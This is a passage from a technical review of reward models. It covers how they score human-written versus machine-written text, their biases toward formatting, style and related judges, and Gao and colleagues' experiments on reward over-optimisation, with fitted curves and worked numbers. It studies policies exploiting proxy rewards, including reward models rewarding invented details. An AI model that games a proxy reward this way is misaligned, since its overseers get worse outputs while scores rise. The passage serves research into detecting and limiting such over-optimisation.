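
Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2, an open reward model, scored 93% on RewardBench but did much worse on literary writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested it on 4,729 comparisons of writing quality from five datasets. The model gave the better text the higher score 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy varied greatly between datasets, as did that of GPT-4o, which received both texts and had to name the better one.

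| Dataset | What it compares | Skywork | GPT-4o as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic Mirror | a prize-winning author with a language model's imitation | 90.3% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and stories by language models | 68.1% | 56.2% |
| LAMP | a language model's drafts before and after editing | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | a prize-winning author with a writing student's imitation | 34.0% | 47.7% |
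| LM Arena | two language models | 55.8% | 55.4% |

Synthetic Mirror bears most directly on the difference between human-written and machine-written text. It used 280 paragraphs by authors such as Alice Munro and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a new version of each paragraph in its author's style, working from a summary of its content. Skywork scored the original paragraph higher in 90.3% of pairs. By contrast, in ReMoDetect's test, also on fiction, GPT-4's stories scored higher than those of Reddit users about nine times in ten.

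The two results could both be right if GPT-4 writes better than most Reddit users and worse than Munro. But the Style Mimic result makes it doubtful that Skywork's scores track fine writing. Both texts in that comparison are human-written, and Skywork scored the student's imitation above the original in 66% of pairs, so whatever raised the scores of the authors' paragraphs in Synthetic Mirror didn't help them against students.

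Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed that the author's paragraph was better in every Synthetic Mirror pair, and nobody compared the two. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, got 100% on this dataset, so a model can score perfectly by recognising which paragraph is machine-written, without judging quality. The prompt also asked for a paragraph in a particular author's style, which the author's own paragraph fits by definition.

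GPT-4o's result is in some ways more worrying for reward modelling, because developers often use language models of this kind to label preference pairs. GPT-4o favoured the machine-written paragraph in 92.5% of pairs, although it had written only half of the imitations itself. A reward model trained on its labels for these paragraphs would learn to score the imitations above the originals, even if Skywork itself scores the originals higher.

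### Machine-written text that sounds human

Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertGenQA*, found that rewording machine-written questions to sound human raised their reward model scores, which suggests that reward models don't prefer machine style in general. They took 147 questions that experts had written for the Federal Railroad Administration's guidance documents, such as whether a railway must report an injury to an employee who works from home. They used GPT-4o to generate thousands of similar questions in three ways, then told it to reword them in the experts' style while keeping the meaning.

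Two reward models scored the questions: Nemotron-70B, from the NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer2, and a 27-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward. Both gave the reworded questions, which were machine-written in a human style, much higher scores than the originals. Nemotron-70B also scored them above the experts' own questions.

This design comes closer than the others to holding content fixed. GPT-4o wrote both versions of each question, so human authorship can't explain the difference in score. The difference may not be purely stylistic either, because some of the original questions are vague fragments, one of them little more than "injury and illness reporting conditions" with a question mark, and rewording could have made them clearer. Shahgir and colleagues show the scores as box plots and don't give the size of the increase.

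The reward scores also didn't track how useful the questions were as training data. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small search model on each set of original generated questions and tested it on the experts' questions. It found the right passage at the first attempt 36.98% of the time after training on the best set and 27.60% after training on the worst. People train reward models to score replies, so using one to score questions is unusual.

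### Mathematics, where correctness and authorship coincide

Mathematics seems to avoid disputes about quality, because a solution is right or wrong. The mathematics part of *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. People wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, so the preferred answer in every pair is the human-written one.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) criticise RewardBench in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* for pairing correct human-written solutions with incorrect machine-written ones. People often skip steps that a language model would spell out, so a reward model can choose correctly by picking the shorter solution, without checking any mathematics. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that RewardBench's correct solutions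 consistently have fewer steps than its incorrect ones.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, RewardMATH, with 483 problems. GPT-4 rewrote each correct solution, so the correct and incorrect solutions are now both in a machine's style. Each correct solution is compared with nine incorrect ones, which came from 14 language models according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. *AceMath* (2024) describes accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics, but around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH.

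Those percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on RewardBench and 10% on RewardMATH. If a reward model won 95% of single comparisons and the nine comparisons were independent, it would win all nine about 63% of the time (0.95⁹). Its successes probably cluster on certain problems, which would raise the expected figure above 63%. The stricter format therefore explains only part of the fall to 30%.

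We can't tell how much of the rest comes from removing the human-written solutions, because RewardMATH also changed the incorrect solutions. Wrong answers from 14 models may be harder to spot than wrong answers from one. An experiment could isolate the effect of authorship by keeping RewardBench's incorrect solutions and replacing only the human-written correct ones with GPT-4's rewrites.

The original pairs could be misleading. OpenAssistant's smaller Pythia model (1.4B parameters) ranked near the top on RewardBench's mathematics, but on RewardMATH it scored below the model that had come last on RewardBench. If its training mixture included HellaSwag, as the 6.9B model's did, it had learned from many pairs in which a short human-written text is preferred to a machine-written one. That would help on RewardBench but not on RewardMATH, though nobody has tested this explanation.

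RewardBench's mathematics problems still limit how large the offset can be. A reward model with a large bonus for all machine-written text would often score GPT-4's wrong solutions above the correct human-written ones. Reward models with accuracy above 95% can't have a bonus on these problems that outweighs everything in the correct solutions' favour, including their brevity. They could still have a small bonus for machine-written text, or a penalty of any size.

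### Measuring the difference at equal quality

To measure an offset, researchers need people to compare or rate the same texts that the reward model scores. Suppose they choose the machine-written response in a share p of mixed pairs. For a reward model on the Bradley-Terry scale, the offset is then roughly

offset ≈ average of [r(machine-written) − r(human-written)] − log(p / (1 − p)),

where each difference is between two responses to the same prompt. Take the 57% that Rosset and colleagues found for ChatGPT. If a reward model scored ChatGPT's answers 2 points higher on average, about 0.3 points would match the annotators' preference and 1.7 would be offset. If it scored them 1 point lower, the offset would be −1.3. This treats the annotators' choices as the measure of quality. If they partly chose ChatGPT for its manner, the true lead is smaller than 0.3 and the offset shifts accordingly.

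*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models often assign substantially different scores to responses with similar average human ratings. Such differences occur even when authorship does not differ, so estimating the score offset between machine-written and human-written text requires averaging over many matched pairs.

Reward model scores can also vary with style when the author stays the same. In *RM-Bench* (2024), GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect responses, each in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. The short chat responses average 40 tokens (pieces of words), and the long formatted ones more than 400. When the incorrect response was longer or had more formatting, the reward models' average accuracy was 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. A score gap between human-written and machine-written responses could therefore come entirely from differences,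 such as length and formatting, that also occur among one model's responses.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing reward models on pairs of responses that differ as little as possible except in correctness, with responses from a variety of models. By the same principle, a test of whether authorship affects scores would compare human-written and machine-written responses of similar length and format that the same annotators rated equally.

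Newer reward models need the same test. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) evaluated how well two Skywork-Reward-V2 models judge whether a text meets a writer's requirements. On its writing tasks, the models' scores correlated with the reference judgements at 75.4 and 82.5 out of 100, against 95.7 for human annotators. The evaluation didn't compare human-written with machine-written text.

HelpSteer2 already contains most of the data needed to test whether reward models score machine-written text higher, because annotators rated both responses in each pair that had one human-written and one machine-written response. A researcher who knew which responses were human-written could select pairs with equal helpfulness ratings and score them with any open reward model not trained on HelpSteer2. Testing models that were trained on it would require new pairs, because those models have already been fitted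 to these ratings.

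## Why does machine-written text score differently, and is the difference a mistake?

A reward model may score machine-written text above human-written text because the machine-written text is better, in which case the higher score is correct. The reward model may also be adding points for layout or tone, the language model may have been trained on similar preferences, or the two models may share a base model. These other causes can produce a score offset, but they don't have to, because people like some of the same layout and tone.

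### Do people prefer machine-written answers?

People who compare answers without knowing the source usually choose the machine-written one. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) tested this with 25 popular questions, most from Quora. Each question had one human-written answer and one each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The 846 participants saw the human-written answer beside one of the others, and those who didn't know the source chose the machine-written answer 71% of the time. In Rosset and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT's answers with the most upvoted forum answers, the figure was 57%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 71% preference corresponds to a score difference of log(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9 points, so a reward model that scored these machine-written answers 0.9 points higher would match the participants' preference.

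Other participants in the same experiment could see the source of each answer and chose the machine-written one 67% of the time, a lead of 0.7 points, so the paper's title overstates the change. The remaining effect may reflect attitudes to the label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge flawed arguments, participants said they strongly preferred comments labelled as written by a person, or by a person with AI assistance. A reward model receives no such label, so the fair comparison is between its scores and blind judgements.

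Raters who aren't told whether a text is machine-written can still guess. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters made over 1,200 evaluations of comments on 50 posts from people seeking advice about their well-being. They flagged comments by GPT-4o and GPT-5 as machine-written far more often than they flagged human-written ones, but still rated the GPT comments higher on every dimension.

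Whether people prefer human or machine writing depends on the kind of text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific passages with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They tended to find the new versions clearer and more exciting, but they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases and disagreed about which version was more trustworthy. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked a small group of people to choose between text written by humans and by GPT-4. They chose GPT-4's version 28% of the time for product descriptions and 60% of the time for abstracts of scientific papers.

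These choices may not measure quality well. In the Quora experiment, each pair of answers totalled nearly 600 words, and participants saw about 4.5 pairs each and finished the survey in 6.6 minutes on average. That is roughly 400 words a minute, faster than most adults read. Many participants must have skimmed, and a skimmer can judge length, layout and tone but not whether an answer is correct. The human-written answers averaged 265 words, against 283 to 351 for the four language models. People may therefore prefer machine-written answers partly for the surface features that critics accuse reward models of rewarding.

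### Points for surface features

To measure how a feature affects a reward model's score, researchers change that feature and leave the rest of the response alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, which are all habits of language models. GPT-4o first rewrote a response to exaggerate one habit, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because a comparison with the original would also have included the other changes GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites a text.

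Four reward models scored 100 such pairs per habit, three prompted language models judged them, and three people voted on each pair. The models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases. Their choice differed from the majority vote in 39.4% of cases, a disagreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues call miscalibration. On average, the amount of a habit had a correlation of −0.12 with being chosen by people and +0.36 with being chosen by a strong reward model, so people mildly disliked the habits that raised the reward model's scores.

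The habits differ in ways the average doesn't show. Reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people mostly agreed and miscalibration was only about 15%, so the extra points for lists are mostly correct by the raters' standard. For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance.

Some of the 39.4% comes from how it is measured. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, so no reward model could get close to zero. Participants could also declare a tie, and the published formula counts anything short of a majority for the exaggerated version as a vote against it. A reward model that scored the exaggerated version slightly higher in a tied pair would count as wrong.

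The bias probably starts in the training data. All four reward models had trained on the same collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, when only one response contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Even a small imbalance can have a large effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair with formatting such as lists or bold type from a training set. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs scored responses with lists above responses without them 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the response with a list always won raised that figure to 77.5%. The same number of pairs favouring bold type raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

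Existing reward models favour some typical chatbot formatting and penalise the rest. The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues with results from *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026). FsfairX and Skywork-V2-8B are open reward models built on versions of Llama 3.

| Feature | Share of responses with it when people compared chatbots: chosen / rejected | FsfairX: how often the response with it wins | Skywork-V2-8B: average change in score from adding it |
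| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold type | 7.6% / 4.5% | 95.5% | +0.39 |
| List | 38.8% / 31.7% | 68.5% | +0.02 |
| Opening such as "Sure" | 7.3% / 6.5% | 59.5% | −0.48 |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% / 15.8% | 28.5% | −1.02 |
| Emoji | 0.07% / 0.62% | 15.0% | −2.20 |

The column for people shows only a correlation, since the chosen responses were also about 20% longer. But both reward models penalise emojis and exclamation marks, so a chatty machine-written reply could easily score lower than a plain human-written one.

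A feature adds to the gap between human-written and machine-written text only if one kind has more of it:

contribution to the gap = (share of machine-written responses with the feature − share of human-written responses with it) × change in score from adding it.

Suppose that 70% of machine-written answers and 20% of human-written ones contain a list. On a broad mixture of prompts, a list raises Skywork-V2-8B's score by 0.02 points, so lists would contribute 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01 points, to the gap between the average scores. But Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that adding a list raised the score by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide, in which case lists would contribute 1.15 points. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much more useful the list makes the guide.

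Researchers can only test the features they think of, so Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search. A language model proposed features that might raise the score, based on responses and their scores. Other models rewrote responses with and without each feature. The search kept features that raised the score but made Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, less likely to choose the response. A language model then proposed variations on those features. Seventeen features reached the final test on new prompts, and ten passed.

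One of the ten was putting three spaces between words, which raised Skywork-V2-8B's scores for answers about politics. In another test, users asked about events that had never happened. Adding invented details to the answer raised its score by an average of 2.52 points, equivalent to a 93% chance of being preferred to the original, but Claude chose the version with invented details only 16% of the time. No people took part, so these results only show disagreement with another language model, though few readers would prefer triple spacing.

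Surface features affect scores, but that doesn't show how much of the gap between human-written and machine-written text they cause. GPT-4o wrote both versions of every response in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, so those pairs don't compare human text with machine text. Almost no chatbot puts three spaces between words, so a reward model's sensitivity to that spacing can't explain much of the gap. The largest gap on record for OpenAssistant's reward model, an AUROC of 92.8%, comes from short stories, which seldom contain lists or bold type. If surface features explain that result, they must be subtler ones, such as sentence rhythm or vocabulary.

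### Training towards similar preferences

In ReMoDetect, Lee and colleagues explain the gap differently. Developers train chatbots to produce text that people prefer, and a reward model estimates what people prefer, so a chatbot's text should score well even on a reward model that wasn't used to train the chatbot.

The mathematics of RLHF makes this precise. Suppose a developer trains a policy against one reward model, with scores r, and a second reward model, with scores r′, then scores the result. Because training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(λr) before rescaling, where λ is 1/β, differentiating the policy's average score on the second reward model gives

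change in average r′ per unit of λ = covariance of r and r′,

where the covariance runs over the policy's responses to a prompt. It is positive when responses that score well on one reward model tend to score well on the other. Training against the first then raises scores on the second. Two reward models may agree because both track quality or because both overvalue bold type, and the covariance includes both kinds of agreement. The explanation is therefore compatible with a deserved difference, a mistaken one or a mixture.

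It also covers only part of the gap. The difference between a chatbot and a person can be split in two:

r(chatbot) − r(person) = [r(chatbot) − r(same model before preference training)] + [r(same model before preference training) − r(person)].

Training on preferences can explain only the first bracket. If language models already score above people after supervised fine-tuning alone, something else explains the second bracket.

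One result from Lee and colleagues suggests that this may be so. Their detector was the version of OpenAssistant's reward model with extra training on human-written and ChatGPT answers. They ran it on text from OLMo-7B-SFT, an open model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The detector's AUROC was 94.1% on biomedical answers, 98.1% on news and 99.2% on stories. For Phi-3 medium, a Microsoft model that did have preference training, the figures were 95.2%, 98.0% and 98.8%, so preference training made almost no difference.

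Lee and colleagues reply that supervised fine-tuning teaches human preferences implicitly, because the example answers are ones that people like. This is plausible, but it would apply to nearly every chatbot, which makes the explanation hard to refute. The detector's result is also ambiguous, because its extra training rewarded ChatGPT's style over a person's. Collections of example answers often include text from ChatGPT or similar models, so the detector may have recognised that style in OLMo's responses. A fairer test would use the unmodified reward model to score one language model's responses before and after preference training.

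Better support comes from comparisons between language models. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, used five open reward models to score many language models' answers to 805 questions. They compared the scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two anonymous chatbots' replies. The scores broadly followed the ratings, but a few language models, all of which had gone through preference optimisation, scored far higher than their ratings justified. The clearest case was a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained with a method called SimPO, which sometimes outscored much stronger models.

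Arena ratings imply how often people should prefer one model to another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

A 100-point lead, for example, means a 64% chance of winning. Zhu and colleagues compared this probability with the one implied by the reward model's scores. They divided the difference by its largest possible value, which is the larger of the Arena probability and 1 minus that probability, so a result of 1 would mean complete disagreement. For the SimPO model against GPT-4o-mini, the result ranged from 0.16 for one reward model to 0.64 for Skywork-Reward. If people chose the SimPO model 40% of the time, 0.64 would mean that Skywork-Reward predicted 78%.

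By the standard of Arena users, preference-trained models can score higher than they should. These comparisons include only machine-written responses, so the result applies to the first bracket and doesn't estimate the second.

### When the writer and the judge are related

Language models often judge text written by related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a small model, the students, on each set of answers. Each large model then compared its own student's responses with those of another student. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a student for habits of style, format or wording that the student learned from the judge or a related model.

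The preference leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The score is the mean of this 20% and the equivalent figure for Gemini's student.

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers | Average preference leakage score |
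| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. If every judge automatically gave higher scores to its own student, the last pair should have shown leakage too. Both large scores involve Gemini, so perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar styles and each scores the other's style about as highly as its own.

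Style accounts for much of the effect. Li and colleagues had another language model rewrite the students' responses to remove distinctive style while keeping the meaning. With a newer Gemini model as judge, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The large models were also no better than chance at recognising their own students' work. When the large models supplied only labels on preference pairs, instead of answers for the students to imitate, the score was 5.2%. In this experiment, students picked up a judge's preferences much more from machine-written responses than from synthetic labels.

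These judges differ from the reward models discussed so far. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model that reads both responses and generates a verdict, so rewording its instructions or swapping the order of the responses can change the outcome. A scalar reward model, such as OpenAssistant's, reads one response at a time and outputs a number, so order can't affect the score. It has also been trained on thousands of preference pairs, which might have removed the preferences of the language model it was built on.

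Some of those tastes seem to survive. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built two reward models from the same preference data, one on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across the ten, reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way. The experiment shows how a base model could lead a reward model built on Llama to give Llama's paragraphs extra points, but it doesn't show that this happens, because it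 tested only single words.

Kinship is unlikely to explain why machine-written text in general scores higher, even with prompted judges. Laurito and colleagues had five language models choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions, with the same five as the writers. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed their 21,828 valid choices to see whether each model favoured its own text beyond what the others did. Let yᵢⱼ be the share of choices in which judge j picks writer i's text over a person's:

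yᵢⱼ = overall average + effect of writer i + effect of judge j + own-text bonus (if i = j) + noise.

The judges' bonus for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance, and the data make a bonus above about 4 points unlikely. By contrast, all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people in the published version of the experiment chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question bears on the company's business. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and other studies that Żatuchin cites found that judges favour text from their own model family by 3 to 12 points.

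Judges don't always favour machine-written text. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), language models judging role-play conversations consistently chose the machine-written reply less than half the time.

For OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, the explanation that the scorer and the writer are related models is even weaker, because DeBERTa and GPT-4 don't derive from a common model. The most likely explanation is the synthetic pairs, which may have taught the reward model to give higher scores to text that shares the habits of the language model that wrote the chosen answers.

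### An experiment to separate quality from offset

None of these studies measured scores and blind human preferences on the same pairs of human-written and machine-written text and then varied the style. An experiment that did so could distinguish between the explanations.

Researchers would start with pairs of one machine-written and one human-written response that blind raters had rated equally, and score them with the reward model. If quality explained the whole gap, the average difference in score would be zero.

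Matching on ratings has a catch, because ratings are noisy. If machine-written responses are better on average, many pairs with equal ratings will contain a machine-written response that the raters happened to underrate. A second group of raters should therefore compare the selected pairs. If they chose the machine-written response 55% of the time, about 0.2 points of the gap would still reflect quality. Zhu and colleagues' method gives a more exact correction than this approximation. It finds the constant Δ for which

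average of σ(r(machine-written) + Δ − r(human-written)) = share of pairs in which people choose the machine-written response.

The offset is then −Δ. If the score differences had a standard deviation of 3 points, the average gap across 900 pairs would have a standard error of 0.1 points.

The next step is to rewrite each response in the other style without changing its content, then rewrite it back. The two rewrites of each response differ in style, but both have been through the rewriting model, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' method. Raters would compare these versions blind too, since rewriting can make a response clearer or lose something important. Suppose the average scores came out as follows, with the first cell set to zero:

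| | Human style | Machine style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content from a person | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Content from a language model | −0.4 | 1.2 |

The original pairs correspond to the top-left and bottom-right cells, so the gap at equal ratings is 1.2 points. Machine style adds 1.6 points to either content. If raters who saw the same content in both styles chose machine style 60% of the time, that preference would be worth 0.4 points, and the reward model would overvalue machine style by the other 1.2. If raters who saw both contents in the same style chose the language model's content 40% of the time, the reward model's 0.4-point deduction for that content would be correct.

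To test the effect of preference training, the researchers could score one language model's responses after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. If the offset already appears after supervised fine-tuning, preference training can't be its only cause. To test whether reward models favour text from their own model family, the researchers could train two reward models on the same preference pairs, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, and have both score text by Llama and by Gemma. If they do, each reward model would show a larger offset for its own family's text, after adjusting for how highly the two reward models together score each writer.

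## How is over-optimisation measured?

Researchers measure over-optimisation by optimising a policy against a reward model in stages and checking at each stage whether the quality of its responses has risen with the score. Scoring a fixed set of responses can reveal a score offset, but not over-optimisation, which only appears as a policy changes.

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues report that it cost $242 to have crowdworkers compare one model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's. With that many comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, which would cost nearly $1,000 for a single point on an over-optimisation curve. In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a reward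 model instead of human judges.

### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, or gold model, was the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues kept it fixed and treated its score as the gold reward.

They next made training data for the proxies. The policy generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts. In most runs, this policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and they always marked the higher-scoring one as chosen. They labelled 100,000 pairs this way and held back 10,000 of them for testing.

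They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. Even the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model, so it could not reproduce the gold model's scores perfectly, just as an ordinary reward model cannot perfectly reproduce people's judgements.

Finally, they optimised against one proxy at a time, using PPO or best-of-n with n up to 60,000. The gold model scored the same responses, but only the proxy's scores determined which ones PPO reinforced or best-of-n kept. To make the two scores comparable, the team shifted both so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. As KL divergence grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell.

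Gao and colleagues use "synthetic" to describe these labels, but the responses in every pair and at every stage of optimisation were also machine-written. The only human-written responses were the demonstrations that the policy had been trained to imitate beforehand.

The experiment therefore never compares human-written with machine-written text. If the gold model added the same bonus to the score of every machine-written response, the bonus would cancel out both when the model labelled pairs and when the team measured gains over the starting policy. Over-optimisation still appeared, so it doesn't require a score offset between the two kinds of text.

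### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted their results against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gain in gold reward over the starting policy followed one formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

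The coefficient a describes the initial rise and b how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the method and on the proxy.

The team chose the formulas by trying several shapes on the data, with no theory behind them. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), but it still predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

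The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the gain is a·d − b·d², so its slope is a − 2b·d, and

d at the peak = a/(2b), gold gain at the peak = a²/(4b).

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so

d at the peak = exp(a/b − 1), gold gain at the peak = b·exp(a/b − 1).

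The formulas also give the point at which the gold gain falls back to zero. For best-of-n, this is d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Take invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, with KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose also that the proxy reward rises by 1 point for each unit of d. (The real proxy rewards rose roughly in this way, though a straight line did not fit them well.)

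| n | KL divergence (nats) | d, and so the proxy gain | Gold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, where n is about 147. The peak is flat enough that going from 16 samples to 256 adds only 0.10 to the gain. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would prefer 10,000 samples to 16, even though this takes 625 times as much sampling and produces worse responses.

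*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula in this example is an upper bound, and gives a simple case in which the bound is far too high. Suppose a model has only two possible responses, equally likely, and one scores higher. Best-of-n picks the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 4.55 nats at n = 256 and keeps growing with n.

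The formula is nearly exact when no response is likely to appear twice among the n samples. If no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Long answers easily meet this condition, since any exact wording is extremely improbable. For one-word answers and n in the thousands, the formula could be quite inaccurate. This error would stretch the horizontal axis and change the fitted coefficients, but not the number of samples at which the gold reward peaks.

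### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of a for every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Even a modest fall in b moves the peak of the reinforcement learning curve a long way, because b appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

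More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Averaged across proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold reward, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more training steps. Larger proxies needed about as much data as smaller ones to pass the threshold, though the team warns that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to the set-up.

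They found no simple rule for how a and b change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later repeated the design with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and found that the highest gold gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Gao and colleagues had expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy faster. They tested only two policy sizes, so the result is suggestive at best.

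Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When the team added one, training settled at a lower KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence did not change, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. The team cautions that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

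KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold reward, and also to reach the same degree of over-optimisation. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. For example, a policy that switched from American to British spelling would move away from its starting point without getting better or worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward.

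### Why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, that both follow bell curves, and that both average zero. Among responses with a given proxy reward,

expected gold reward = proxy reward × V(gold) / (V(gold) + V(noise)),

where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. Half of every apparent gain is noise, but the gold reward never goes down.

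For the gold score to fall, either the noise must include more extreme errors than a bell curve allows, or the relation between proxy and gold must change as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues think the second is mainly responsible. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy score will keep rising with length even after the policy's answers have grown longer than any in those pairs and extra length no longer helps. On this reading, the noise lowers a and the failures on unfamiliar text produce b.

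### Noisy labels and open models

Gao and colleagues' labels were perfectly consistent, which human labels never are. They had also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but dropped this after getting noisier results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models and tested whether the pattern survives when a quarter of the labels are wrong. (Their main interest was in combining several reward models as a remedy.)

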